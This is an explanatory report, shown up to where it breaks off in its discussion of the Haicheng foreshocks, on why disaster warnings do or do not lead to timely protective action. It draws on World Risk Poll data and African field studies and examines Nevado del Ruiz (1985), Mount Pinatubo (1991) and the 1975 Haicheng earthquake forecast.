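# Disaster and hazard warnings that produced timely protective action

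## What a warning is meant to do, and how it fails

A disaster warning is a message that a specific harm may come, sent to people who can still do something about it. Weather services warn of storms and floods, volcano observatories warn of eruptions, and health agencies warn of epidemics. Their purpose is to prompt protective action, meaning any step that reduces the harm if the hazard arrives, such as leaving a floodplain, screening travellers or repairing faulty computer code. The time between a usable warning and the harm is the lead time, and it has to be longer than the protective action takes. Ten minutes is enough for a family to get into a cellar before a tornado, but not enough to evacuate a city.

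The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines an early warning system as monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness combined so that people can act in time. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025) cites that definition and a UN estimate that a day's notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by up to 30%. But a country can have such a system and still lose people who knew the danger was coming. The warning-response gap occurs when a warning is available but does not lead to protective action in time. Anyone who hopes people will act on warnings about newer dangers, including advanced AI, has reason to ask when people have acted on warnings in time before.

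### How wide the gap is

The broadest measure comes from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *Warned but not ready, global poll finds* reports that Gallup held more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025. Interviewers asked adults who had been through a disaster in the previous five years whether a warning came for the one that affected them most, and whether they could act on it.

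UNDRR's *Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026) uses the survey answers to describe 100 people caught in a disaster. About 51 had a warning and could act on it, 29 had a warning but could not act, and 20 had no warning. So 29 of the 49 people whom the system failed had been warned. Coverage has also been growing. Gallup's *Early Warnings Before Disasters* put the share of people with at least one warning at 70% in the 2023 survey, compared with 80% now. If this growth continues, people who were warned but could not act will make up a rising share of the remaining failures.

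Under half of the people who received warnings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries could act on them, compared with 71% to 75% in richer countries. People were also more likely to act if they had a household disaster plan or felt able to protect their family. Among those who received a warning, 83% of people with both took action, compared with 60% of those with only the confidence, 50% of those with only a plan, and 27% of those with neither.

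These numbers are only correlations, and a household may feel able to protect itself because it has a car and some savings. They also rely on people's memories of events up to five years old, and "able to act" can mean anything from moving the furniture upstairs to leaving town. The poll excludes people who died, so it probably makes the warnings look somewhat more effective than they were.

### From detection to action

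A successful warning passes through about seven steps. People detect a change, interpret it as a sign of a particular harm, compose a message and transmit it. The recipients then have to believe it, decide what to do, and manage to do it. Every step has to work, so the whole warning is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work only about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power), which shows how a system can fail half the time even when the people in it are fairly competent. The calculation is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and people make up for some failures themselves, for instance by phoning a neighbour.

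*From warning to action* (2026), published by the Red Cross network's Global Disaster Preparedness Center (GDPC), brings together three African field studies that show failures at nearly every link in the warning chain. In Kolwa East, a lakeside ward in Kenya, floods are hard to detect because rain in distant highlands can push Lake Victoria back over the land on a day when no rain falls locally, so residents can't tell from the sky that a flood is coming. The messages there are also poor, telling residents to move to higher ground when the whole ward is flat, or to go to an evacuation centre that doesn't exist.

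Cyclone Freddy killed 676 people in Malawi in March 2023, although forecasters had predicted the flood eight days ahead. The forecast passed from the national agency to district councils, then to local committees and finally to residents, and many households in the area that the researchers surveyed heard of it only the day before. The warning they heard mentioned prolonged rainfall, so they expected rain rather than a flood, and few had ever seen a flood that bad. Of the 378 households surveyed, 78.6% received a warning, 40% took any early action and 30.7% evacuated before the water came. The only evacuation centre served 63 square kilometres, and many people could not reach it or feared that they would have nothing to eat there.

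A warning can fail because people doubt it, or because they believe it but decide not to act on it. Some residents of informal settlements in the Nigerian cities of Akure and Lagos doubted that anyone could predict the weather. Others accepted the heat warnings but went out to work anyway because they would lose a day's pay by staying indoors. One of them told the researchers that being short of money was worse than the heat.

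GDPC concludes that the gap is mainly one of capacity: people understood the danger but lacked the means to act. That fits Nigeria well. It fits Malawi only in part, because a flood forecast there spent a week in offices and was then issued as a message about rain, which is a communication failure. *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* (Tozier de la Poterie, Villatoro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 14 countries and found problems with both communication and capacity. Messages came late or in technical language, and people who did understand them often lacked transport or cash. The studies concentrate on isolated and marginalised communities, so they are better evidence of where systems fail than of how often they fail.

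### What people do when a warning arrives

Even people with money and a clear message seldom move at once. They first look for confirmation by calling relatives, turning on the television or checking whether the neighbours are packing. Disaster researchers call this milling. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018), a review of several decades of mostly American research, reports that it happens regardless of the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. During milling, people work out whether the message is true, whether it applies to them and what they should do.

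Then they gather the family. Parents fetch children from school, and households with pets wait until they can bring the animals. After that, they fuel the car, pack clothes and food, and lock up the house. All of this uses up lead time, so a planner who counts only the driving time to safety will issue the order too late, even if everyone obeys it.

The wording of a message can shorten the delay. The National Academies list five things a message should contain: what to do, by when, which places are in danger, what the hazard is and what it could do, and who is sending the message. Instructions and timing seem to matter most. One research team tested American mobile phone alerts and found that they would work better if they gave the time left until impact instead of the alert's expiry time, as was the practice. Longer notice doesn't always help. For tornadoes, the best lead time is between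 15 minutes and a little over 30, and people given much more than that are less likely to follow the advice promptly.

Milling also explains why repetition works. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *From alert to agency* reports that 37% of people who received one warning could act, compared with 51% of those who received two and 64% of those who received three. A second channel does some of the checking people would otherwise do themselves, though well-connected people may also be better off to begin with. Seeing other people act has a similar effect. In Malawi, households that saw their neighbours take precautions were readier to take their own.

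Who delivers the message also matters, and the most trusted person may not be the best informed. Fearnley's *World Risk Poll reveals why some warnings are not heard or acted on* reports that in the 2021 poll, 14% of people in low-income countries named local religious leaders as the source they would trust most about hazards, second only to local news media. Past experience usually makes people respond faster, but *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* cites studies in which people who had been through a mild event took it as typical and underestimated the next one. The same paper notes that most of this research covers single events in a few places, many of them in the United States, so nobody knows how well the findings apply elsewhere.

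### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

The disaster at Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes, suggests that better science alone is not enough to protect people. On the night of 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption melted part of the ice cap and released lahars, fast flows of volcanic mud and debris, which came down the river canyons at up to 45 kilometres an hour. One destroyed the city of Armero. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) gives estimates of between 20,000 and 24,000 dead there, and as many as 1,800 more near the town of Chinchiná on the other side of the mountain.

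Detection had worked. Climbers began reporting earthquakes and gas plumes in December 1984, and in March 1985 a UN scientist, John Tomblin, inspected the volcano and recommended seismographs, a risk map and an emergency plan. The National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of the same study, reports that the first four seismographs were installed in July and by August were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS, the national geological institute, pointed out that about a quarter of such episodes around the world had accompanied large eruptions. A minor eruption of steam, ash and rock on 11 September got the government's attention.

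Interpretation also worked, up to a point. INGEOMINAS finished a preliminary risk map on 7 October. Its geologists could not say when Ruiz would erupt, but they put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100% if it did. Both the October map and a November revision showed mud covering all of Armero, and copies hung in local civil defence offices. Officials also handed out thousands of pamphlets. The one for Tolima, Armero's state, included the right instruction, to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills if a mudflow came, but on the same page as advice on sweeping ash off the roof and covering one's nose with a wet handkerchief.

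The first problem was disbelief, more among officials than among residents. Members of the Colombian Congress complained that the geologists and the civil defence agency might scare the public, and local officials also feared panic. The American study team later looked for signs of public fear and found none. Nobody alive had seen the 1845 mudflow that killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where Armero later stood, and a 1985 civil defence booklet on about a dozen hazards left out volcanoes.

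On 12 November geologists climbed to the summit and saw no clear sign of an imminent eruption. The next day ash fell in northern Tolima. At its regular 5 p.m. meeting, the regional emergency committee asked the police to prepare their stations for mudflows, then discussed the agenda for a bigger meeting two days later. Then the Red Cross heard by radio that conditions in the north were back to normal. In Armero, according to the US Geological Survey's *Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009), the mayor and the priest had assured people that they were safe for the night. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* quotes a resident who went to the church when the ash began to fall and was told by her priest to enjoy the beautiful show.

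A storm hid the eruption from Armero, and people who saw it had no quick way to pass the word. According to the National Research Council, information from the instruments was supposed to reach residents through scientists in the city of Manizales, an emergency committee there, regional and local officials, relief agencies, and then radio stations and priests. No official warning reached the people of Armero through this chain, and most of them were in bed. A nearby hillside would have been safe. *Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia* records that houses and towns high enough above the rivers escaped damage.

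Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, blames the disaster on "cumulative human error". Voight argues that the government behaved responsibly on the whole, but was unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and that the science was not precise enough to give a reliable warning at the last minute. The government's reluctance is understandable, since an evacuation in early October would have kept a city's population away from home for more than a month before anything happened. But waiting for a clearer sign works only if the government can still reach people once the sign appears, and nobody had made sure of that in Armero.

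### What would count as success

In this report, protective action is timely if it began before the harm, resulted from the warning, and lowered the toll.

Each test excludes some responses that might otherwise look like successes. Many of the households in Malawi that moved did so after the flood had arrived, so they fail the test of timing. Cause is harder to establish. A few people living near Ruiz left the riverbanks in October 1985, apparently because of the public information campaign, but they had also noticed that the rivers were unusually dirty and might have left anyway. Some Malawian families piled up sandbags in time and because of the warning, but the flood was so large that most of the barriers did little to reduce the toll. Judging the toll also requires estimating the counterfactual toll, the harm that would have occurred had nobody acted. Nobody can observe that harm, and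 the agencies that issue warnings have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

Four conditions might explain why some warnings pass these tests when so many fail, but the record may not support these hypotheses.

The first is escalating signals. A precursor is an observable change that comes from the same process as the later harm. People may find it easier to act when precursors grow stronger or more frequent as the harm approaches, as they did at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. Ruiz produced a strong signal in September but no clear one on the day before the disaster. Precedent means an earlier disaster of the same kind that the people or institutions at risk remember, and Armero's had happened 140 years before.

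Clear ownership means that a named person or body has both the duty and the authority to issue the warning or act on it. Tolima had a committee rather than a clear owner. Cheap action, finally, is protective action that costs little compared with the loss it may prevent. Evacuating a city on an uncertain forecast is expensive, and politicians also fear a false alarm, though how much harm false alarms do is a question for research.

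The Ruiz warning fell short on all four conditions, but this is weak evidence that the conditions matter, because the list could have been based on Ruiz itself. A fair test needs cases where people acted in time although one condition was missing, and cases where all the conditions held and nobody acted.

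## Escalating signals: Mount Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo is a volcano on Luzon, the largest island of the Philippines. About a million people lived around it in June 1991, when it produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century, yet the eruption itself killed only a few hundred. The case is a useful test because people had no precedent to rely on. Pinatubo had last erupted about 500 years earlier, and many people living nearby didn't know it was a volcano. The signals escalated only in the last two weeks before the eruption, and by then people had already done much of the work that made the evacuation possible.

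In July 1990 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 kilometres from Pinatubo. A few weeks later a group of Aetas, the indigenous people who lived on the mountain, gave the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) the first report of trouble: rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. A missionary, Sister Emma Fondevilla, led the group. PHIVOLCS sent a team, which found steam rising from an area where steam was normal, and blamed the landslide on aftershocks and heavy rain. In a memo to the provincial governor on 6 August, quoted in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, the team wrote that the phenomenon was "not related with any volcanic activity".

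That may have been wrong. Wolfe and Hoblitt suggest with hindsight in *Overview of the Eruptions* that these events marked the volcano's reawakening. But the memo was a reasonable reading of one ambiguous report. PHIVOLCS's director described the report by phone to Christopher Newhall, a volcanologist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), who also could not tell whether an eruption was coming. "There was nothing you could hang your hat on," Newhall recalled in Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

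### April and May: finding the cause

On 2 April 1991, after two weeks of earthquakes that villagers could feel, steam explosions opened a line of vents 1.5 kilometres long on the north side of the mountain. Sister Emma was back at PHIVOLCS within two days. On 5 April its staff set up the first seismograph near the volcano, which recorded more than 200 small earthquakes in 24 hours. Although they could not say whether an eruption would follow, PHIVOLCS recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit. About 5,000 Aetas moved into camps, though some later went home.

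PHIVOLCS had few instruments to spare, because Taal, a volcano much closer to Manila, was also showing signs of unrest. PHIVOLCS asked the USGS for help, which kept a team and equipment ready for such crises. The American aid agency that funded the team was reluctant at first, and approved the trip only after two weeks and an intervention by the US ambassador. Three scientists arrived on 23 April. They and their Philippine colleagues set up an observatory in an apartment at Clark Air Base, an American base at the eastern foot of Pinatubo.

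Scientists first had to find out what was causing the earthquakes and steam. Underground water might be boiling, a nearby fault might be slipping, or magma might be moving. Only magma could produce a very large eruption. Boiling water should cause only shallow earthquakes and release very little sulphur dioxide, because most of the sulphur in such water is in hydrogen sulphide. A slipping fault might put all the earthquakes to one side of the volcano, and it would also release little sulphur dioxide. Magma could cause earthquakes at various depths, with or without sulphur dioxide.

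By 7 May the new instruments could locate the earthquakes. One cluster, about 5 kilometres northwest of the volcano and 4 to 6 kilometres deep, was too deep for boiling water but could have come from a fault. The other was shallow, under the north flank, and fitted all three explanations. The locations couldn't settle the cause, so the team needed to measure the gas. They had no suitable small plane, so on 13 May they took readings from an American military helicopter, whose rotor blades interfered with the signal. They measured about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day, which ruled out the fault and made boiling water unlikely to be the full explanation. By 28 May emissions had risen tenfold, to more than 5,000 tonnes a day, and the team concluded that magma was rising.

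Later research suggests that the sulphur dioxide readings were a poorer measure of the magma's ascent than the team thought. Groundwater absorbs sulphur dioxide, so the increase may have occurred because water under the volcano was boiling away and letting more gas through. Magma was still the likely source of the gas.

They were right to want more than one kind of evidence, though. On 19 May an overseas colleague who had analysed the early earthquake records faxed to say that the swarm was "not very dangerous", although it needed watching. Punongbayan and colleagues think this advice could have been disastrous without the gas readings, because people in the Philippines often deferred to foreign experts.

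Harlow, Power and colleagues report in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption* that earthquakes continued at a high but roughly constant rate of 50 to 150 a day until the end of May. Much volcanic unrest dies away without an eruption, and the team knew of large volcanoes in Papua New Guinea, California and Italy where similar earthquakes had gone on for years. An official who demanded clear evidence of an approaching eruption would have had good reason to wait in late May.

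### Preparing without a forecast

Nobody had monitored Pinatubo before, so the team could not promise to predict an eruption. On 13 May it introduced a scale of five alert levels. The alert began at Level 2, which meant that magma was probably involved and could eventually cause an eruption. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks if the trend continued, Level 4 that one was possible within 24 hours, and Level 5 that one was in progress. The scale also set minimum waits before anyone could lower the level, because volcanoes sometimes go quiet just before they erupt.

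The alert levels were mainly meant to give officials steps they could tie plans to in advance. The civil defence office, the provinces and the American bases began to draft evacuation plans loosely linked to the levels. Officials who couldn't interpret a seismogram could still understand that Level 4 was worse than Level 3 and that it meant people near the volcano had to leave. The plans were still unfinished when they were needed. Officials had postponed a test of the communication system from 5 June to 8 June, and by then the volcano was too active for the test to take place.

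Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could set the alert level. This mattered because scientists worked on both sides of the mountain and at headquarters near Manila, and did not always have the same information. Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, recalls that Punongbayan gave the public a simpler and more certain picture than the field scientists would have given, because Filipinos expected scientists to know the answer. If the volcano had not erupted, he could have lost his job, as a Philippine weather forecaster had for a lesser mistake.

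His authority had limits, and it was much less clear who was responsible for the response than for the warning. PHIVOLCS could recommend evacuations, but ordering them was mainly up to governors and mayors. Three provinces met at the summit, and two of the three governorships were in dispute. An election was coming, guerrillas controlled the upper slopes, and the Philippines and the United States were negotiating over the bases.

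The team also studied the volcano's past eruptions to show officials what was at stake. Geologists examined aerial photographs, walked the river valleys and collected charcoal from old deposits for dating. The dates suggested an eruption every 500 to 1,000 years. The geologists had no time to map each eruption separately, so they combined them into a single worst case and added a buffer of 1 to 2 kilometres around the known reach of pyroclastic flows, which are avalanches of hot ash and gas. The map still had question marks on it when officials began to receive it on 23 May.

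Every past eruption of Pinatubo that the geologists could identify had been large. They could therefore tell officials that they didn't know whether or when the volcano would erupt, but that an eruption would almost certainly be serious. This was probably the most useful thing anyone said in May, because it gave officials a reason to plan before the scientists could offer a date.

On 17 May the team showed the head of civil defence and the commanders at Clark a probability tree. It branched at each uncertain step: whether the magma would erupt, how large the eruption would be, whether pyroclastic flows would go east, and how far. The chance of each outcome was the product of the chances along its path. The chance of flows reaching Clark came to about 3%, an estimate that could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. Air Force officers considered even 3% too high. Punongbayan and colleagues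 say they don't know how much the tree influenced later decisions.

Most people needed something more concrete than a probability tree or a hazard map. After the Nevado del Ruiz disaster, the volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made a film that showed what pyroclastic flows, mudflows and falling ash do to people and houses. It gave people who had no memory of an eruption an example from elsewhere. The team showed an advance copy to everyone from President Corazon Aquino to village residents and left about 50 copies behind. Audiences usually reacted with shock and disbelief, but the film slowly won over some of the sceptics.

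The best evidence that the film helped comes from villages where an Aeta organisation called LAKAS was active. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that everyone surveyed there had received the warning, and that all but one old man prepared and left promptly. These residents had seen the film, but members of LAKAS had also reported the first explosions to PHIVOLCS, so they were worried about the volcano before they saw it, and their organisation could spread the warning. The film probably helped, though it is hard to say how much.

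### Two weeks in June

The alert levels and evacuation zones in the table come from Punongbayan and colleagues. Other accounts give dates for the zones that differ by a couple of days. Tayag and colleagues date the full 20-kilometre zone to 7 June, and Wolfe and Hoblitt date the 30-kilometre zone to 12 June.

| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Evacuation radius | People who had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
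| Early April | No scale yet | 10 km | About 5,000 |
| 13 May | 2 | 10 km | Some had gone home |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | Rising |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, plus 14,500 from Clark |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | More, during the eruption |

Around 1 June a new cluster of earthquakes began close to the summit, between the surface and a depth of 5 kilometres, as rising magma broke the rock above it. Ash emissions also increased, but sulphur dioxide emissions fell from more than 5,000 tonnes a day on 28 May to 260 on 5 June. The team suspected that the gas could no longer escape and that pressure was building. Because more gas had meant more danger in May, the drop could easily have been mistaken for good news.

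The number of earthquakes would also have misled a layman. Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz's *The West-Side Story* gives daily counts for the station nearest the west side of the summit, which recorded 178 earthquakes on 10 May but only 90 on 5 June, when PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 3. The location, size and type of the earthquakes had changed. The signals at Pinatubo did escalate, but it took specialists to see this, at least until the ash clouds became obvious.

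On the evening of 3 June the specialists discussed going to Level 3 but decided to wait, because Pinatubo had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised the level two days later, partly because of a report of a new spine of lava, which turned out to be false. On 7 June the earthquakes intensified, a tiltmeter showed the upper slope swelling, and a column of steam and ash rose 7 to 8 kilometres. PHIVOLCS declared Level 4. The next morning observers saw a small dome of lava, which confirmed that magma had reached the surface.

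Then a day passed without an explosion, and journalists complained that the prediction had been wrong. On the afternoon of 9 June, PHIVOLCS observers 22 kilometres northwest of the summit saw billowing ash clouds run 4 or 5 kilometres down the valleys. They took these for pyroclastic flows, and PHIVOLCS declared Level 5. Later flights showed that the clouds had moved slowly and left only a thin layer of ash. The growing lava dome already counted as an eruption in progress under the scale's wording, but the team had meant Level 5 for a large explosive eruption, which hadn't started.

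The mistake led more people to leave. More Aeta villages evacuated, bringing the total to about 25,000 people. On 10 June, 14,500 Americans drove from Clark to the naval base at Subic Bay, about 40 kilometres southwest of the volcano. The mayor of Angeles City, next to Clark, accused the Americans of overreacting and causing panic. The scientists also moved to the far edge of Clark, and they think this may have helped persuade some of the remaining doubters.

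On the morning of 12 June, the first large explosion sent ash at least 19 kilometres into a clear sky. After that, few people needed to be persuaded of the danger. More explosions followed at shorter and shorter intervals over the next three days, until the main eruption began at 1.42 p.m. on 15 June. It lasted about nine hours, and pyroclastic flows covered about 400 square kilometres, nearly the same area that the map had shown.

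### Who heard and who left

Within a month of the eruption, PHIVOLCS surveyed 234 residents chosen at random from areas within 40 kilometres of the summit. Tayag and colleagues report that 71% had known before 9 June that an eruption was coming, a few of them only from what they had seen themselves. Among those with forewarning, 82% took some protective action, including 46% who evacuated. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 46% is a share of everyone with forewarning or only of those who acted. The 82% overstates how many people protected themselves, because it includes people who looked for confirmation or watched for further signs, which is known as milling and doesn't protect anyone by itself. Milling was still an appropriate response at that stage for people living further out, since nobody had yet asked them to leave.

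All but five of the 234 eventually evacuated, though some left during the eruptions. About 58% left when and as officials advised, and 11% left before they received an order or without one. Another 29% either delayed or sent some of the family away while others stayed or kept going back. Of the people who received an evacuation order, 30% got it two or more days after officials issued it.

The survey could include only survivors, so it missed anyone who died because they stayed. Tayag and colleagues consider this bias insignificant, and they are right about the percentages. About 372,000 people lived in the survey area, so even 300 deaths would be less than 0.1% of them, and a random sample of 234 people would probably not have included a single victim. The bias matters more for the question of why people stayed, because those who stayed longest were most likely to die. Tayag and colleagues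 don't discuss the bias introduced by the interviewers, who were PHIVOLCS staff and local teachers asking people whether they had followed PHIVOLCS's own advice.

Accounts from informants give some of the reasons people didn't evacuate. Some people thought that the eruption would be too weak to reach them, or that their god, Apo Namalyari, would protect them. Others didn't want to abandon a harvest that they needed to repay loans. One man who stayed told a reporter that his family feared the volcano but would die if they left their water buffalo. Another group was ready to leave on 15 June but couldn't read the signs showing which village each bus was for. After hearing twice that they were on the wrong bus, they were so embarrassed that they went back up the mountain to shelter in caves. In the hamlet of Lomboy, a pastor persuaded a reluctant group to go, but they put off leaving until the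 next morning, and pyroclastic flows killed them overnight.

### Where the warnings fell short

Most of the people killed in the eruption died away from the mountain, under collapsing roofs. Punongbayan and colleagues count about 180 of these deaths and another 50 to 100 from other causes, including pyroclastic flows and mudflows. Typhoon Yunya arrived on the same day as the main eruption. It spread the ash in every direction and soaked it with rain, making it too heavy for many buildings.

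The team had expected ash but treated it mainly as a nuisance. On 14 June they warned that the typhoon would change where the ash fell, but few of the warnings stressed that roofs might collapse. Better advice might not have helped much, because people would have had to clear their roofs as the ash fell, and Newhall points out that nobody wants to be on a roof during a typhoon with lightning and heavy ashfall. The large buildings that seemed the natural refuge had wide roofs, which were more likely to give way. The evacuation zones were simple circles because officials found those easiest to use. The 40-kilometre order on 15 June got some people out from under dangerous roofs, but it also sent away others who would have done better to stay and clear theirs.

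The death toll is uncertain. Punongbayan and colleagues give 200 to 300 and Newhall about 400, while the U.S. Geological Survey's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* gives more than 840 and attributes most of them to roofs. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the lower ones and may include people who died later from other causes. Times Higher Education's *In the shadow of the volcano* reports that disease killed about 900 people in the evacuation camps, most of them Aetas, which is about three times Punongbayan and colleagues' upper estimate for the eruption itself. Many of these people would have needed camps anyway, because the eruption destroyed their villages, but the deaths show that evacuees also needed protection from disease.

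The team lost time it could not spare because officials were sceptical. Few of them had heard of pyroclastic flows. Some suspected the scientists of working for the American military, grabbing land or raising money for their agencies. Officials from Angeles City missed a briefing on the hazard map on 27 May and did not get one until about a week later. The team later thought it should have brought in leaders who had faced a volcanic disaster elsewhere, because a mayor will listen more readily to another mayor than to a scientist.

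The wording of the alert levels also caused trouble. The scientists used "eruption possible within 24 hours" to mean that they could no longer rule one out. Many people took it to mean that an eruption would come within 24 hours, or in exactly 24 hours. One military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark, until scientists and other commanders corrected him. His reading was the dangerous one, because there might have been no time left.

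A year later the scale caused too much alarm. In July 1992 a new lava dome began to grow in the crater. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5, although it saw no need to evacuate anyone beyond the existing 10-kilometre danger zone. Local officials remembered what Level 5 had meant in 1991, and one town ordered villages between 10 and 20 kilometres from the volcano to leave. A radio announcer told listeners, falsely citing PHIVOLCS, that Pinatubo would erupt within 72 hours. In a second survey of 130 people in that area, 8% had received an evacuation order that PHIVOLCS had not recommended. One community sent its women, children and old people to evacuation centres for about three months.

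PHIVOLCS kept the alert at Level 5 for months while residents could see no eruption, and Punongbayan and colleagues think this probably lost it some of the trust it had won. In December 1992, PHIVOLCS revised the scale so that Level 5 required a large explosive eruption, and changed "24 hours" to "hours to days". The original scale could describe only steadily escalating crises well, and it had worked in 1991 partly because that crisis escalated steadily.

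### How many lives the warnings saved

Punongbayan and colleagues write that more than 60,000 people heeded the warnings and fled, and that more than 20,000 of them "escaped certain death". The 20,000 figure appears to cover people who lived where no one could have survived, and it is close to the number of Aetas who lived on the slopes.

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives and perhaps as many as 20,000. Its minimum is lower even though it covers more groups: the Aetas, the Americans at Clark, and people in the lowlands who fled or sheltered under strong roofs. One likely reason is that it allows for Aetas who would have fled the steam and earthquakes without any forecast. Neither publication shows a calculation, and Newhall, who helped run the response, is an author of both.

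The lower figure is easier to defend. Some villagers had left on their own after the explosions of 2 April, and by 14 June 99% of the people surveyed knew about the danger, many because they had seen the eruptions. Even without scientists there, people would have had three days to flee after the explosion of 12 June. Many would have done so, though those who had refused to leave until trucks came for them might not have got far enough. The figure of 20,000 is best read as the number of people in the path of the eruption, and 5,000 as a cautious guess at how many of them would have stayed.

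Either figure would make the response a success by the standard set earlier, because people moved before the harm occurred. Tens of thousands of them moved before the explosions of 12 June, so those explosions could not have prompted them to leave.

### How much was luck

According to the 1997 fact sheet, the low death toll was not due to good luck. But a 2021 paper by Newhall, the fact sheet's first author, lists many ways the effort could have failed, several of which depended on what the volcano did.

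The magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May. The team would then have emptied villages and alarmed three provinces for nothing, and people would have been harder to persuade the next time. The magma could also have risen faster. The scientists finished their basic package of data, maps and advice only a few days before the unrest began to escalate on 3 June. They became confident of an eruption on 6 June, and the first large explosion came six days later. If the escalation had begun three weeks earlier, the team would not yet have had an alert scale or a hazard map.

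In *Precursory Deep Long-Period Earthquakes at Mount Pinatubo*, White describes an earlier signal of about 600 unusually deep earthquakes, which started on 26 May and outnumbered all such earthquakes reported from similar volcanoes. The team missed them at the time because it lacked the software and the hours to find them. They might have given the team several more days if anyone had known what they meant.

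The size of the eruption and the order of events were also lucky, and the typhoon was the only large piece of bad luck. The hazard map had understated the worst case. Fieldwork after the eruption showed that some prehistoric eruptions had been several times larger, and Newhall estimates that a repeat of those could have killed as many as several hundred thousand people. Pinatubo also produced a visible lava dome and then a series of moderate explosions in good weather before its main eruption, which convinced most of the remaining sceptics while there was still time to leave. Evacuations continued into the early hours of 15 June. Newhall is sure that more Aetas would have died if the volcano had gone straight to its main eruption.

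The three clear days were lucky, but they would have been of little use if people had not had trucks and camps and known how far to go. Some of the luck came from human error. A few days before the first large explosion on 12 June, officials moved an evacuation camp from Ugik, 12 kilometres from the summit, to a site further away because Level 5 had been declared by mistake. The explosion sent a surge of hot ash down the western slopes that nearly caught a group of reporters at Ugik. On 2 June Richard Hoblitt, one of the USGS scientists, had objected that the alert scale made no allowance for a sudden eruption with little further warning, and this explosion was very much like that.

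## Ambiguous signals: the Haicheng earthquake, 1975

At 7.36 p.m. on 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake wrecked Haicheng, a town of about 100,000 people in Liaoning Province in northeast China. Many people in the area were outdoors in the snow, some because officials had told them to leave their houses and others because smaller earthquakes had frightened them. About 2,000 of the region's million people died. Some months later the Chinese government announced that its scientists had predicted the earthquake, and many foreign seismologists wondered whether China had solved one of the hardest problems in their field.

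The escalating signals before the Haicheng earthquake were harder to interpret than those at Pinatubo. Volcanologists at Pinatubo could tell whether magma was rising, and the mountain produced three days of visible explosions before its main eruption. Seismologists have no comparable way to tell that a fault is about to slip. People around Haicheng acted on signs that nobody could interpret with confidence, and some of those signs were unrelated to the earthquake.

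### The official account

The New Zealand seismologist R. D. Adams toured the area in September 1975 and believed he was the first foreign seismologist to do so. His paper *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975* (1976) describes a forecast that narrowed in stages.

By about 1970 the State Seismological Bureau had marked Liaoning as an area of unusual risk, because large earthquakes in 1966, 1967 and 1969 seemed to be moving towards it. In June 1974 the bureau narrowed the forecast to southern Liaoning and expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 that year or the next. Surveys had shown that the land around the port of Yingkou was tilting and sinking by 3 to 5 millimetres a year. On 13 January 1975 the bureau told the provincial Communist Party committee that a large earthquake could come soon. County governments heard this on 28 January, and villagers began to prepare tents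 and plan how to look after old people. Small earthquakes started on 1 February. At 2 p.m. on 4 February, Yingkou and Haicheng counties received a warning to expect a large earthquake within two days, and it came five and a half hours later.

The details of the forecast are less orderly than this summary, which makes it resemble the rise through Pinatubo's alert levels. An earthquake of magnitude 7.3 releases about 90 times as much energy as one of magnitude 6. As late as January, the warnings also covered Dandong, 170 kilometres to the east. Adams understood that the June 1974 meeting had also picked out two other regions of China, but he could not learn which, so the failed forecasts cannot be counted from his account. The surveys are also doubtful evidence because, according to Beijing Review (2013), the movements were within the margin of error.

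Only the last stage told anyone when to leave the house, and Adams writes that it rested on the small earthquakes.

### What foreshocks can show

A foreshock is an earthquake that comes shortly before a larger one in the same place. Seismologists can identify it only after the larger one happens, because until then it looks like any other small earthquake. Usually the activity dies away. In southern California, only about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. Many large earthquakes have no detectable foreshocks.

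The Haicheng foreshock sequence was unusually clear. Earthquakes send out a fast wave and a slower one, and the delay between their arrivals gives the distance to the source, as with lightning and thunder. On 1 February the seismograph station nearest to the later epicentre recorded a tiny shock of magnitude 0.4 with a delay of 2.5 seconds, which put it about 20 kilometres away. The station had apparently never recorded one so close. It recorded 527 shocks before the main earthquake, all with almost the same delay, so they must have come from one small volume of rock.

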